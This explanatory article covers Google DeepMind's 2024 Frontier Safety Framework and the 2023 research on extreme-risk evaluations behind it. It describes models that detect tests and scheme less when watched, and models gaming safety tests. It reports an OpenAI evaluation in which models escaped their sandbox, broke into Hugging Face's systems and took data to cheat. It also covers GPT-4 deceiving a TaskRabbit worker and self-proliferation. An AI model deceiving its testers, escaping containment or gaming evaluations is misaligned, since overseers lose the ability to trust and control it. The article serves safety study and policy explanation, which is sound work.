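# Google DeepMind's First Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) and the Research Behind It

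## What was the Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's policy for its most powerful AI models. It set out which abilities would make a model severely dangerous, how staff would notice a model getting close to them, and what protections they might then add. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models, published the first version on 17 May 2024.

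Two texts appeared that day. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, a blog post by Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe (2024), explained the idea to general readers. The policy itself is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a seven-page technical document labelled "Version 1.0". Dragan ran Google DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organisation, and she and Dafoe helped to lead its main team on existential risk (danger to humanity's survival), according to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. In the framework's acknowledgements, Google credits eight people with developing it and lists seven leaders above them, including King, Dafoe and the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google also thanks METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for its expertise.

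A small team at Google DeepMind led the work, but the policy covered all of Google. Shah and colleagues treat this as the main difference from what smaller AI companies had done, because Google runs frontier models in many products, while a start-up may have one chatbot and one API. More people at Google therefore have to agree on any rule and carry it out.

Two of those smaller companies had already published similar policies, Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier developer with such a policy. Google has since replaced version 1.0 three times, most recently with version 3.1 in April 2026. That was still the newest edition in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security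 to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

### The three steps

In the framework's first step, Google's staff traced the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm in four areas (autonomous action, biology, cyberattacks and AI research). They then identified the smallest set of abilities a model would need to play its part in such harm, which the framework calls a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. One of the seven CCLs in version 1.0 is the ability to let an amateur carry out a cyberattack severe enough to disrupt critical national infrastructure. The second step was to test models regularly with "early warning evaluations", designed to alert Google before a model reached a CCL. When one did, the third step was to draw up a response, using security measures against theft of the model and controls on what users could get a released model to do.

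Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, a report for the news site Semafor published the same day as the framework, described testing at the time as ad hoc. "Red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, would spend weeks or months trying prompts that might get round a model's safeguards, and the company would then use various techniques to correct the model's behaviour. Google's plan added thresholds fixed in advance and a timetable for testing.

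If the framework's tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody starts work on the response. Albergotti reports that critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, doubt that people would recognise a superintelligent model fast enough for it to matter. Their objection concerns systems far beyond most of the thresholds in version 1.0, which largely concern people misusing a model. But a milder form of it applies to any test, because when a model fails a task, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may just not have found the way to make it succeed.

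### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Gemini 1.5, which Google was rolling out in the spring of 2024, was a frontier model. A program that beats every human at chess is not one, because it can only play chess. Google used the term throughout version 1.0 of the framework without defining it. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier Safety* defines frontier models as "our most powerful foundation models", where a foundation model is a large model that can serve as the base for many products. By 2026 the framework had a glossary, which, Rijo reports, defined the term by comparison with the general capabilities of "other Google models". Under any of these definitions, a model that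 was a frontier model in 2024 stops being one as stronger models arrive.

*Capability* is what a model can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do in practice. A model that can write working malware but refuses every request for it has the capability but lacks the propensity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an earlier paper by Google DeepMind researchers and outside colleagues, assigns a separate kind of test to each. Version 1.0 of the framework deals almost entirely with capability. This focus suits a policy about misuse, because an attacker who gets past a model's safeguards can use everything the model can do. It is much less suited to models that cause harm on their own initiative. Google listed "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act adversarially against humans, as a subject for future versions.

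*Model weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them from a company's servers could run the model on his own machines, where the company could not filter his requests or close his account. He could also train the model to stop refusing requests. Google says it guards weights because their release may allow "the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

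Such a theft is also permanent, because the company has no control over a file on somebody else's disk, and the thief may have passed on copies before anyone notices. The same is true when a developer releases weights on purpose, as Google does with its smaller Gemma models. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary of that year's international safety report, relays the point that nobody can recall a model after such a release.

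*Fine-tuning* is an additional, usually much shorter, round of training on a finished model. A bank might fine-tune a general model on thousands of its own customer conversations to get a better help-desk assistant. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Google lists this "safety fine-tuning" among its safeguards. Someone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it to comply with those requests instead.

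*Scaffolding* is the set of tools and code that turns a model into a working system. A language model on its own only produces text, so if it is asked to find the fault in a broken website, it will return some suggestions. If a program runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back to it, stores its notes and lets it try again, the same model may find and repair the fault without any change to its weights.

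In a footnote, Google defined a model's capabilities to include whatever it could do after "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Testers therefore cannot clear a model just because it fails a task in its original form. They have to estimate how well it would do after a skilled outsider had trained it further and given it good tools. This is the right thing for a company worried about theft to estimate, but it is difficult. Google wrote in the same document that it was still working to give its evaluators state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, so that they would not underestimate them.

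### Its stated status

Google made modest claims for version 1.0, calling it "exploratory" and acknowledging that the research behind it was preliminary. It wrote that it was "piloting" this version and expected it to change substantially. It aimed to have the framework implemented by early 2025, which it anticipated would be "well before these risks materialize". In the blog post, Dragan and colleagues described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and wrote of having the framework "fully implemented" by early 2025. Albergotti instead reported that Google planned to start implementing its tools by 2025.

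When Google published the framework, it believed nobody had yet built the models the framework was meant for. The evidence for that belief came largely from its own testing. Shah and colleagues wrote that Google had run and reported dangerous capability evaluations on Gemini 1.5, and that they thought these were sufficient "to rule out extreme risk with high confidence". Google was judging its own model, but publishing the results gave outsiders something to check. In October 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out in its frontier safety summary that the new Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds, which by then came from a later version of the framework.

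The caution about the research was fair. Later in May 2024, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that the science of evaluations still needed investment, research and collaboration (*Inside DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations*). Albergotti found the framework "light on technical details" about how the evaluations would work, and thought it was unclear whether the technology existed to make the plan succeed.

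Google was still piloting the framework on 20 August 2024, when Shah and colleagues posted a summary of their team's work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Some commentators had observed that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, and said this was because the science was at an early stage. They wrote that what mattered to them was whether the company did the work. That is a reasonable position for the people doing it, but everyone else had to treat version 1.0 as a statement of Google's intentions and judge it by the company's later conduct.

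### What it covered and what it left out

Google confined the framework to severe risks that arise from powerful capabilities "at the model level", so it focuses on the model and what people could do with it more than on the behavior of any one product that runs on it. The company chose the framework's four domains because its initial research suggested that future models were most likely to pose severe risks there. For autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, Dragan and colleagues wrote, the main aim was to assess how far "threat actors" could use an advanced model to do severe harm. Machine learning research raised a different concern, because a model good at it might help other dangerous capabilities to spread, or speed up AI progress until nobody could manage it.

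Google continued to handle other harms through its existing practices under the AI Principles, its general code for work on AI. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or repeats prejudices can hurt people, but neither failing would bring a model closer to a CCL. Alignment research, which Dragan and colleagues describe as training models to act in accordance with human values and societal goals, also ran separately. They presented the framework as a complement to this research.

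The boundary between the two regimes was blurry. Google did not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money, so the company used its own judgement to decide which harms were grave enough for the framework. The boundary also did not always follow the size of the danger. Google DeepMind was already testing its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in May 2024, but version 1.0 has no CCL for any of them, and Google named them only as candidates for a later edition. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would have fallen under those existing tests, because the framework's biosecurity thresholds covered only biological threats.

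## What did DeepMind's 2023 paper on extreme risks propose?

In May 2023, a year before Google introduced the framework, Google DeepMind researcher Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors published the idea behind it in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers should test their most powerful models for abilities that could lead to disaster, and let the results shape decisions about training, releasing and guarding them.

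Shevlane's co-authors included people from two rival laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit whose testing team later became METR. Others worked at policy institutes or at universities, including Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montréal. Allan Dafoe, who helped announce the framework in 2024, was also a co-author.

The paper is a proposal and presents no tests or scores of its own, although it mentions some early testing by others. Shevlane (2023) explained the proposal to general readers in a 25 May blog post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. When Google published its framework a year later, Albergotti traced it to this work on "early warning" systems.

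### Extreme risks and two kinds of test

AI researchers already had benchmarks for familiar faults, such as making misleading statements, making biased decisions and copying copyrighted text. Shevlane and his co-authors wanted to add tests for harm on a much larger scale. Their examples of "extreme" harm were tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, and grave disruption of the social and political order, such as the outbreak of a war between states.

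The paper's numbers are rough, and political disruption is even harder to measure, but the numbers are more specific than any explanation of "severe" that Google later gave in version 1.0 of its framework.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" described two ways a model could do such harm. A person might misuse it, or it might act harmfully without anyone intending it to, because developers' methods for steering what a model learns are imperfect. In the blog post, Shevlane cited earlier Google DeepMind research on systems that learned to pursue the wrong goal even though their developers had rewarded them correctly.

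Dangerous capability evaluations measure how far a model could threaten security, influence people or escape oversight. Alignment evaluations measure how likely the model is to use those abilities for harm, and test for behaviour such as seeking power, resisting shutdown, or pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user gave it.

A model can also fail the second type of test and pass the first. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that breaks rules while trying to be helpful. Such a model is misaligned but may be too weak to do real damage.

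### The nine dangerous capabilities

The authors drew up a list of nine capabilities for developers to test.

| Capability | What a model that had it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, write code to exploit them and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Make people believe falsehoods, or pass as human, while keeping track of what it has to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
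| Political strategy | Work out how somebody could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use |
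| Self-proliferation | Break out of the system it runs on and obtain the money and computers to keep itself running elsewhere |

Several of these capabilities are harmless on their own. A haulage company, for example, could use a model that plans well over many steps. Shevlane expected the most dangerous cases to involve several capabilities together. He noted that the model would not need to have them all, because the user might have some and the model could get others from hired workers or other AI systems. In ARC's tests of GPT-4, for instance, the testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs.

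The list doesn't indicate how much of a capability is too much. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, observed that existing models could basically already deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. He also saw the beginnings of persuasion and long-term planning. A model that can write a convincing scam email has some offensive ability, but it is nowhere near an extreme risk, unlike a model that can shut down a power grid. Google had to set such thresholds for version 1.0, in which it kept cyber-offence, AI development, biological weapons and a form of self-proliferation.

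Drawing the lines is difficult because a model's score is a poor guide to what a particular person could do with it. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer the model brings a given actor to a given harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. In one study it cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the several stages of the work. The models would therefore seem much more dangerous in an assessment based only on written procedures than in one based on the laboratory trial.

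### The rule of thumb

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is badly aligned.

Under this rule, a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus counts as highly dangerous, even if it refuses every request for such help and no customer has ever asked. This is a sensible place to start, because a developer can measure what a model can do more easily than predict who will use it or how it will behave in untested situations.

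The rule allows the release of such a model but puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model would behave as intended. Nobody knew how to obtain that assurance, and the researchers expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. For example, a model's reply that it does not mind being shut down reveals very little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

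"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested several ways to get better evidence about a model. Testers could cover a very wide range of situations and set "honeypots", staged opportunities for the model to misbehave when it seems no one is watching. Researchers could also study how behaviour carries over from one setting to another, or examine the model's internal workings for signs of its goals and of knowledge that it misreports.

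Stein-Perlman (2023), who shared the paper online on the day of Shevlane's blog post, called it the first great public account of how such tests could help avert an existential catastrophe. A later review on the same page, *DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks*, found that the paper had aged well except for its reliance on alignment evaluations, a big exception. The reviewer thought these evaluations could offer little evidence against catastrophic misalignment. The reviewer argued that once dangerous capabilities appear, developers should assume a model is misaligned and use "control", meaning precautions intended to work even if the model is trying to cause harm. This criticism is fair, and it applies the paper's own rule of thumb more strictly than its authors did.

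### From before training to after release

The paper also set out a blueprint for using the tests throughout a model's life, with four aims: responsible training, responsible deployment, transparency and appropriate security.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that before training a large new model, a developer would test earlier models and smaller experimental ones, and use the results to try to forecast what the new one would be able to do. The developer would use this forecast in a risk assessment, and decide from that whether to go ahead. During training, it would test the unfinished model at intervals. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. It could then look for the cause, change its training methods, or settle for a smaller or weaker model.

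Pausing was the boldest part of the proposal, since it leaves very expensive computers idle while competitors carry on. It was also vague, because "Model evaluation for extreme risks" gave no score at which a developer should stop and no standard the developer would have to meet before starting again.

Before release, the developer would run a fuller set of tests and give outside researchers and auditors enough access to run their own. Shevlane told Kahn in an interview that outside testers brought benefits including accountability and a check on the developer's safety claims. The developer would use the results in a second risk assessment to decide whether, when and how to release the model. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed things a developer could adjust, including the number of users, the model's access to the web or to tools for running code, and whether customers could fine-tune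 it. A developer worried about cyberattacks might release a model without letting it run code.

The paper extended these checks to models that a company uses only internally, saying that such use "could require" testing beforehand. AI researchers and engineers rely on these models to write code, and a model able to slip subtle vulnerabilities into that code could weaken the company's own systems before any customer had used the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) went further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests on a finished model may come too late if the model is powerful and misaligned, because training it and using it internally could already lead to a loss of control.

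After release, the developer would keep testing and monitoring the model, and could restrict or withdraw it at any time. New tools or additional training might make an old model more dangerous, so any update that could raise the risk would need its own tests. A large update might go through the whole process again. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" suggested judging the size of an update by the amount of extra training or by the gain on standard benchmarks. Google later based its testing schedule on a similar idea. If it turned out that a model could have been recognised as unsafe before its release, outside auditors could examine how the company came to approve it.

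For transparency, companies would report worrying results to one another, to outside auditors or to regulators, and would share their risk assessments before release. They would also publish scientific findings and give demonstrations to help policymakers and the public understand the dangers. Kahn compared the proposed incident reporting after release to the system for recording harmful side effects of approved medicines.

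"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended that developers plan their security against spies and thieves, disloyal staff, and the model itself. It suggested isolating risky models from other computers, using AI to help monitor their behaviour, and being able to cut off their access quickly. It also recommended requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems on which a model is developed and run.

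### Why the tests might miss something

Much of the proposal depended on tests that hardly existed in 2023. ARC had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI had tested how well GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations and whether it could buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind researchers were working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word. The authors acknowledged that outside auditing was also underdeveloped, and that even a mature set of tests would not catch every extreme risk.

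Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. A very capable model might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, and a model that is safe alone might become dangerous when it can use other models released later. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts would miss, so nobody would have written a test for them.

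A model may also have abilities that its developers have not discovered. The paper's example is GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries.

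Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't rule out that it has more. They are less pessimistic about tests for misuse, because testers only have to find what an attacker could find. Testers might manage that if they had advantages attackers lacked, such as a version of the model without safety training. They would lose much of this advantage if someone stole the model's weights, so the value of the tests depends partly on the company's security.

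Forecasts from smaller models work well if abilities grow gradually, but some abilities appear only in larger models, which the paper called "emergence". On certain tasks, performance gets worse as models grow before it improves again. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the milder one meant to give warning of it. They name Google's 2024 framework among the company policies that rely on a gap between the two.

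The paper's most troubling example was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during a test because it detects that it is being tested. In 2023 this was largely a theoretical worry. By 2026 there was good evidence for one part of it, that models can recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models distinguishing test settings from real use more often than before, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

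*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic found signs in a model's internal activity that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of an evaluation of destructive coding. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%. Alignment tests seem to be especially easy to spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real use. When the researchers simulated real use instead, the rates were within 2.6 times the real ones, so better test design can remove much of the problem.

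A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. But Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and less when they introduced such reasoning. At least some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore came from the model's belief that it was being tested.

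The same paper gives a hypothetical example of how much this could matter. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer will tolerate 10% in real use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognises a test, its true rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%, so it passes despite being far over the limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal such a gap. A model that does something in every test and never in real use has the same average as one that does it half the time in both. Developers can find the gap only by measuring behaviour in each setting separately and comparing the results.

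All this makes the paper's warning about overtrust more pressing. A company that trusts its tests too much may release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back.

### Risks from the testing itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also warned that testing could make things worse. Data for measuring a dangerous skill can help someone train a model to have it, and published results might encourage governments to start new weapons programmes. If companies shared results before releasing a model, rivals might learn that they were behind and spend less time on safety to catch up.

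Developers might also train their models to pass the safety tests. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" compared this with Volkswagen, whose cars met pollution limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. Even a company that never trained on the tests may gradually end up favouring training methods that produce models good at appearing safe, if it keeps discarding models that fail.

A test could also do damage directly. The paper warned that a badly run test of whether a model could spread itself might end with the model spreading. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, in which models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment. According to CSIS, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The models had been told to solve a test and used real offensive skill in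 a way their operators did not intend, so they showed both the capability and the misalignment that the paper proposed to measure separately.

### How it was received

Some of the press coverage made the proposal sound more finished than it was. Tech Monitor's *Google DeepMind builds ‘early warning system’ to spot AI risks* described a framework for detecting hazards in a model before they became a problem, although the paper's authors had built no such system. Kahn was more interested in who had written the paper than in its details. Competition was making AI companies more secretive, and OpenAI had declined to publish even basic information about GPT-4. He was encouraged that rivals were still willing to work on common safety standards, but doubted they could easily continue without a government-sponsored process.

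Protesters had picketed Google DeepMind's London headquarters that same week. Kahn wrote that the most sensible course might be to do as such protesters asked and stop building more powerful systems until people understood how to control them. Failing that, he considered a shared framework better than nothing. Shevlane told him that any standard for deciding whether a system is safe to release requires tools for finding out what the system can do and where it goes wrong.

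"Model evaluation for extreme risks" ends by recommending that governments require outside audits of highly capable models and make clear in regulation that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks. It also recommends that leading developers invest in research on evaluations, give outside researchers access to their models and help educate policymakers. Developers should also "craft internal policies for conducting, reporting, and responding appropriately to the results". The Frontier Safety Framework was Google's attempt to write such a policy.

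## How did the research become a company framework between May 2023 and May 2024?

Google DeepMind first outlined a policy of this kind for the British government. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked the laboratory how it kept its most advanced models safe, and other companies received similar requests. Britain was about to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the replies on 27 October in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Google DeepMind's reply, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), was a long open letter that included a rough design for a framework.

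The UK government used the term "responsible capability scaling" for strengthening safeguards as the measured abilities of models grow. Google adopted the term in version 1.0 of the framework, citing the government's guidance and documents by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework therefore drew on other organizations' policies as well as Google DeepMind's own research.

### The review process Google already had

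Much of the letter described a process already in place. A Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with researchers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment for any model that might pose risks, and updated it as the model developed. The assessment and any test results then went to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the laboratory's senior leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council recommended whether to continue developing or releasing the model, and on what conditions. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page, the co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who helped announce the framework in 2024.

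Google had a separate, company-wide Responsible AI Council that included senior executives and handled new and high-risk questions about developing and releasing models.

These bodies judged models case by case. Google DeepMind tested the language models then in use mainly for content safety and fairness, and it was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities. The council could ask experts for their opinion, but it would have had few measurements of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

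### The draft design

Google DeepMind was exploring an "end-to-end" framework for future models, covering each model from before its training until after its release. Staff would sort models into categories of potential risk, each with recommended safeguards.

Before training, staff would give a new model a provisional category. They would predict its performance, compare it with similar models that had already gone through the process, and allow a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not much stronger than predicted. Some categories might require safeguards even at this stage.

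After training, staff would apply the safeguards for the model's provisional category. A team that wanted lighter safeguards would have to submit its model to an expert committee, which could change the category after considering test results, red-teaming and guidelines from the analysis of each area of risk.

Suppose staff expected a new model to be much better at biology than its predecessor, and so put it in a category that required strict security. If the finished model turned out to be mediocre at biology, it would keep that security until the committee had seen the evidence and agreed to relax it.

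For the riskier categories, Google DeepMind was considering:

- strict information security
- a way of tracking where the model and its derivatives were in use, so that the company could reverse a release
- an internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities
- disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders"

The 2023 design treated a lack of evidence about a model as a reason for caution. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "restrained and cautious" where it had little evidence and much uncertainty. Under Version 1.0, a model keeps Google's ordinary safeguards until it passes an early warning evaluation, and staff draw up a response only then. Version 1.0 therefore depends much more on the tests being right. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the 2023 design would still have left some extra protection in place, provided staff had put the model in a high enough category at the start.

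The earlier design was weak because it relied on predicting a model's abilities, and Google DeepMind acknowledged in the same letter that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly in larger models. A model that did better than predicted would start with too little protection, and its developers would have no reason to send it to the committee. Staff would have to catch the mistake during training.

The letter also mentioned guidelines for translating test results into recommended safeguards. Google published no such guidelines in version 1.0. It listed the thresholds and the grades of protection separately and left the matching for later. The 2023 design was more complete in this respect, but it was only a sketch of one approach, which Google DeepMind did not promise to adopt. Google DeepMind considered these methods unlikely to be necessary for the models available at the time, but wanted to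 prepare early.

### What Google DeepMind thought of its own tests

A system like this needs good tests, but Google DeepMind wrote that evaluation was "much harder than it looks" and advised against relying on it as a failsafe. There were no standard tests for dangerous capabilities, and realistic tests, such as experiments in a biology laboratory, sometimes faced practical and legal obstacles.

Google DeepMind also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. The 2023 paper's comparison with Volkswagen concerns the same danger.

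Even a perfect test would not settle where to draw the line. In its letter, Google DeepMind called this a normative decision, one that depends on values as well as measurement, and wrote that it had to be taken "in a legitimate way". That is hard to disagree with, but Google soon made this decision for itself when it chose the seven thresholds in version 1.0.

The letter divided testing among three groups. Teams building a model use tests to improve it. Separate internal teams run tests withheld from the developers and report to the governance bodies. Outside testers look for problems that Google's staff have missed. Withholding some tests partly guards against Goodhart's law, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

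### What the tests on Gemini 1.0 found

Google launched Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. At first it said only that it was testing the models for dangers such as biohazards, persuasion and cyberattacks, but it later published a summary of the results. Testers had checked Gemini Pro and the larger Gemini Ultra for most of the capabilities listed in the 2023 paper.

To test cyber-offence, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The models had a command line, which let them run programs and see the results. Ultra solved some entry-level challenges. All the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning, and they were poor at finding security flaws in source code.

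In the persuasion and deception tests, the models talked one-to-one with human participants. They sometimes deceived or influenced people, but the overall results were mixed.

For the self-proliferation tests, the testers turned the models into autonomous agents, programs that can take a series of actions without a person directing each one. They gave the agents difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. The agents did not come close to succeeding on most of these tasks.

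The Gemini tests of situational awareness were narrower than the definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They checked whether a model would work out that it could change the computer systems around it when it had an incentive to do so. Without hints, the models generally didn't notice that they could. That was reassuring about one kind of misbehaviour, but it did not show whether Gemini could tell when it was being tested.

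Google also tested the models' knowledge of weapons. Experts graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, using criteria that included accuracy and how far a non-expert could act on the answer. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 questions with fixed answers, which needed no human graders. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

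These results apply only to the models of that winter, and they fit Google's claim in May 2024 that the severe risks lay beyond existing models. But the summary contained hardly any scores, so readers could see that the agents had failed at most tasks but not by how much. Google had also not yet published any thresholds to compare the results with. It described the tests as an early warning system that showed where to invest in safety. Version 1.0 made the consequence of a warning more definite by requiring Google to draw up a response plan.

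### From the tests to the framework's four domains

In the October letter, Google DeepMind had prioritized four areas for new tests: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" (a model's ability to keep copies of itself running and adjust to new conditions). The framework's four domains are almost the same, except that machine learning research replaces persuasion and manipulation.

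The letter contains a hint of this addition, as Google DeepMind mentioned future models that could fine-tune and operate other high-risk AI systems. The removal of persuasion is more puzzling, because it was among the few areas in which Gemini 1.0 had had some success, and Google gave no reason in version 1.0 of the framework for leaving it out. Google may have done so because it is difficult to say how persuasive a model must be before it can cause a disaster, whereas an attack on a power grid is a fairly clear case.

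Google ran the dangerous capability tests only on versions of Gemini with new or greater abilities, but checked every version that went into a product against its ordinary safety policies. This makes sense because experiments with human participants and expert graders are slow and expensive, but someone then has to decide which versions are different enough to test. In the framework, Google tried to make that decision less arbitrary by setting a numerical target for how often to test.

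### What outside testers could see

A few independent groups also tested Gemini Ultra over several weeks. They covered autonomous replication, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as social harms such as unfair treatment of particular groups. Google gave them guidance on scope, but they designed their own tests and wrote their own reports.

They worked with a version of Ultra that had already had safety training. Some of them could turn down or switch off certain filters, but Google did not give them the model's weights or its version from before fine-tuning. Google wanted most of their tests to reflect what an ordinary user would experience.

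This kind of test is useful for judging a product, but it shows less about what a thief could do with the weights, because a refusal may come from the safety training.

Google continued the dangerous capability tests with Gemini 1.5. Shah and colleagues write that their team regularly runs and reports these tests, and also did so for Gemma 2, whose weights Google released publicly. They were proud of "setting the bar on transparency" and hoped that other laboratories would follow. Both the claim about transparency and the team's confidence that the Gemini 1.5 results ruled out extreme risk are assessments of its own work.

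### The evaluations paper of March 2024

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, published in March 2024, described the tests of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team more fully. Shah and colleagues called them the broadest suite of such evaluations published so far, and believed they had influenced tests at other organisations. The Frontier Safety Team then coordinated work on the framework across Google. According to Dragan and colleagues, the team's job was to improve the science of assessing frontier risks and to refine the framework as that science improved.

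The tests focused especially on autonomous agents built on language models. The team ran the tests on Google's most advanced models and studied two ways to anticipate what later models might do.

The team's researchers looked for ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails. Suppose two agents each have to rent a server, install a copy of a model on it and start the copy. One gives up immediately, while the other does everything correctly until the final command. A pass-or-fail test gives both the same result, although a modest improvement might be enough for the second agent to succeed. A company that wants a warning before a model becomes dangerous needs to tell these cases apart.

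The team also asked expert forecasters to predict future capabilities. If better security takes a year to put in place, a company needs some idea of what its models will be able to do a year from now, and testing today's model is not enough to show that. Forecasts can be badly wrong, so a company can use them to prepare early but should still test its models.

Dragan and colleagues wrote that these methods "could form" a future early warning system, so the methods were still experimental when Google adopted a policy that depended on such a system. Google already had research on forecasting by then, but version 1.0 listed forecasting the arrival of CCLs as future work.

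### The people who worked on both

Eight of the ten Google DeepMind researchers who co-wrote the 2023 paper appear in the framework's acknowledgements. Lewis Ho, who is listed first, and Sebastian Farquhar were among the eight people who developed the framework, and Allan Dafoe was one of its leaders. Google names the other five, Toby Shevlane, Mary Phuong, Will Hawkins, Iason Gabriel and Vijay Bolina, among 26 further contributors.

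The page of version 1.0 that introduces early warning evaluations links to Shevlane's blog post about the paper. This link is more direct evidence that the paper shaped the policy than the overlap in staff, which does not prove it.

Six of the framework's eight developers had not co-written the paper, and none of the paper's eleven outside co-authors appears in the framework's acknowledgements. Researchers from rival laboratories could agree on what developers in general should do, but Google's own managers had to accept the framework and its engineers had to be able to carry it out.

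The only outside organisation that Google thanked by name was METR, which had published its own account of responsible scaling policies in September 2023. Google did not say that METR had reviewed or endorsed the finished framework.

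## Which capabilities did the framework treat as critical?

Google had tested Gemini 1.0 for dangerous capabilities but had not published any level at which a result would be alarming. Version 1.0 of the framework set seven such levels, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (R&D).

### How Google derived a level

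To set a CCL, Google traced the main paths to severe harm in a domain and looked for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to contribute to that harm.

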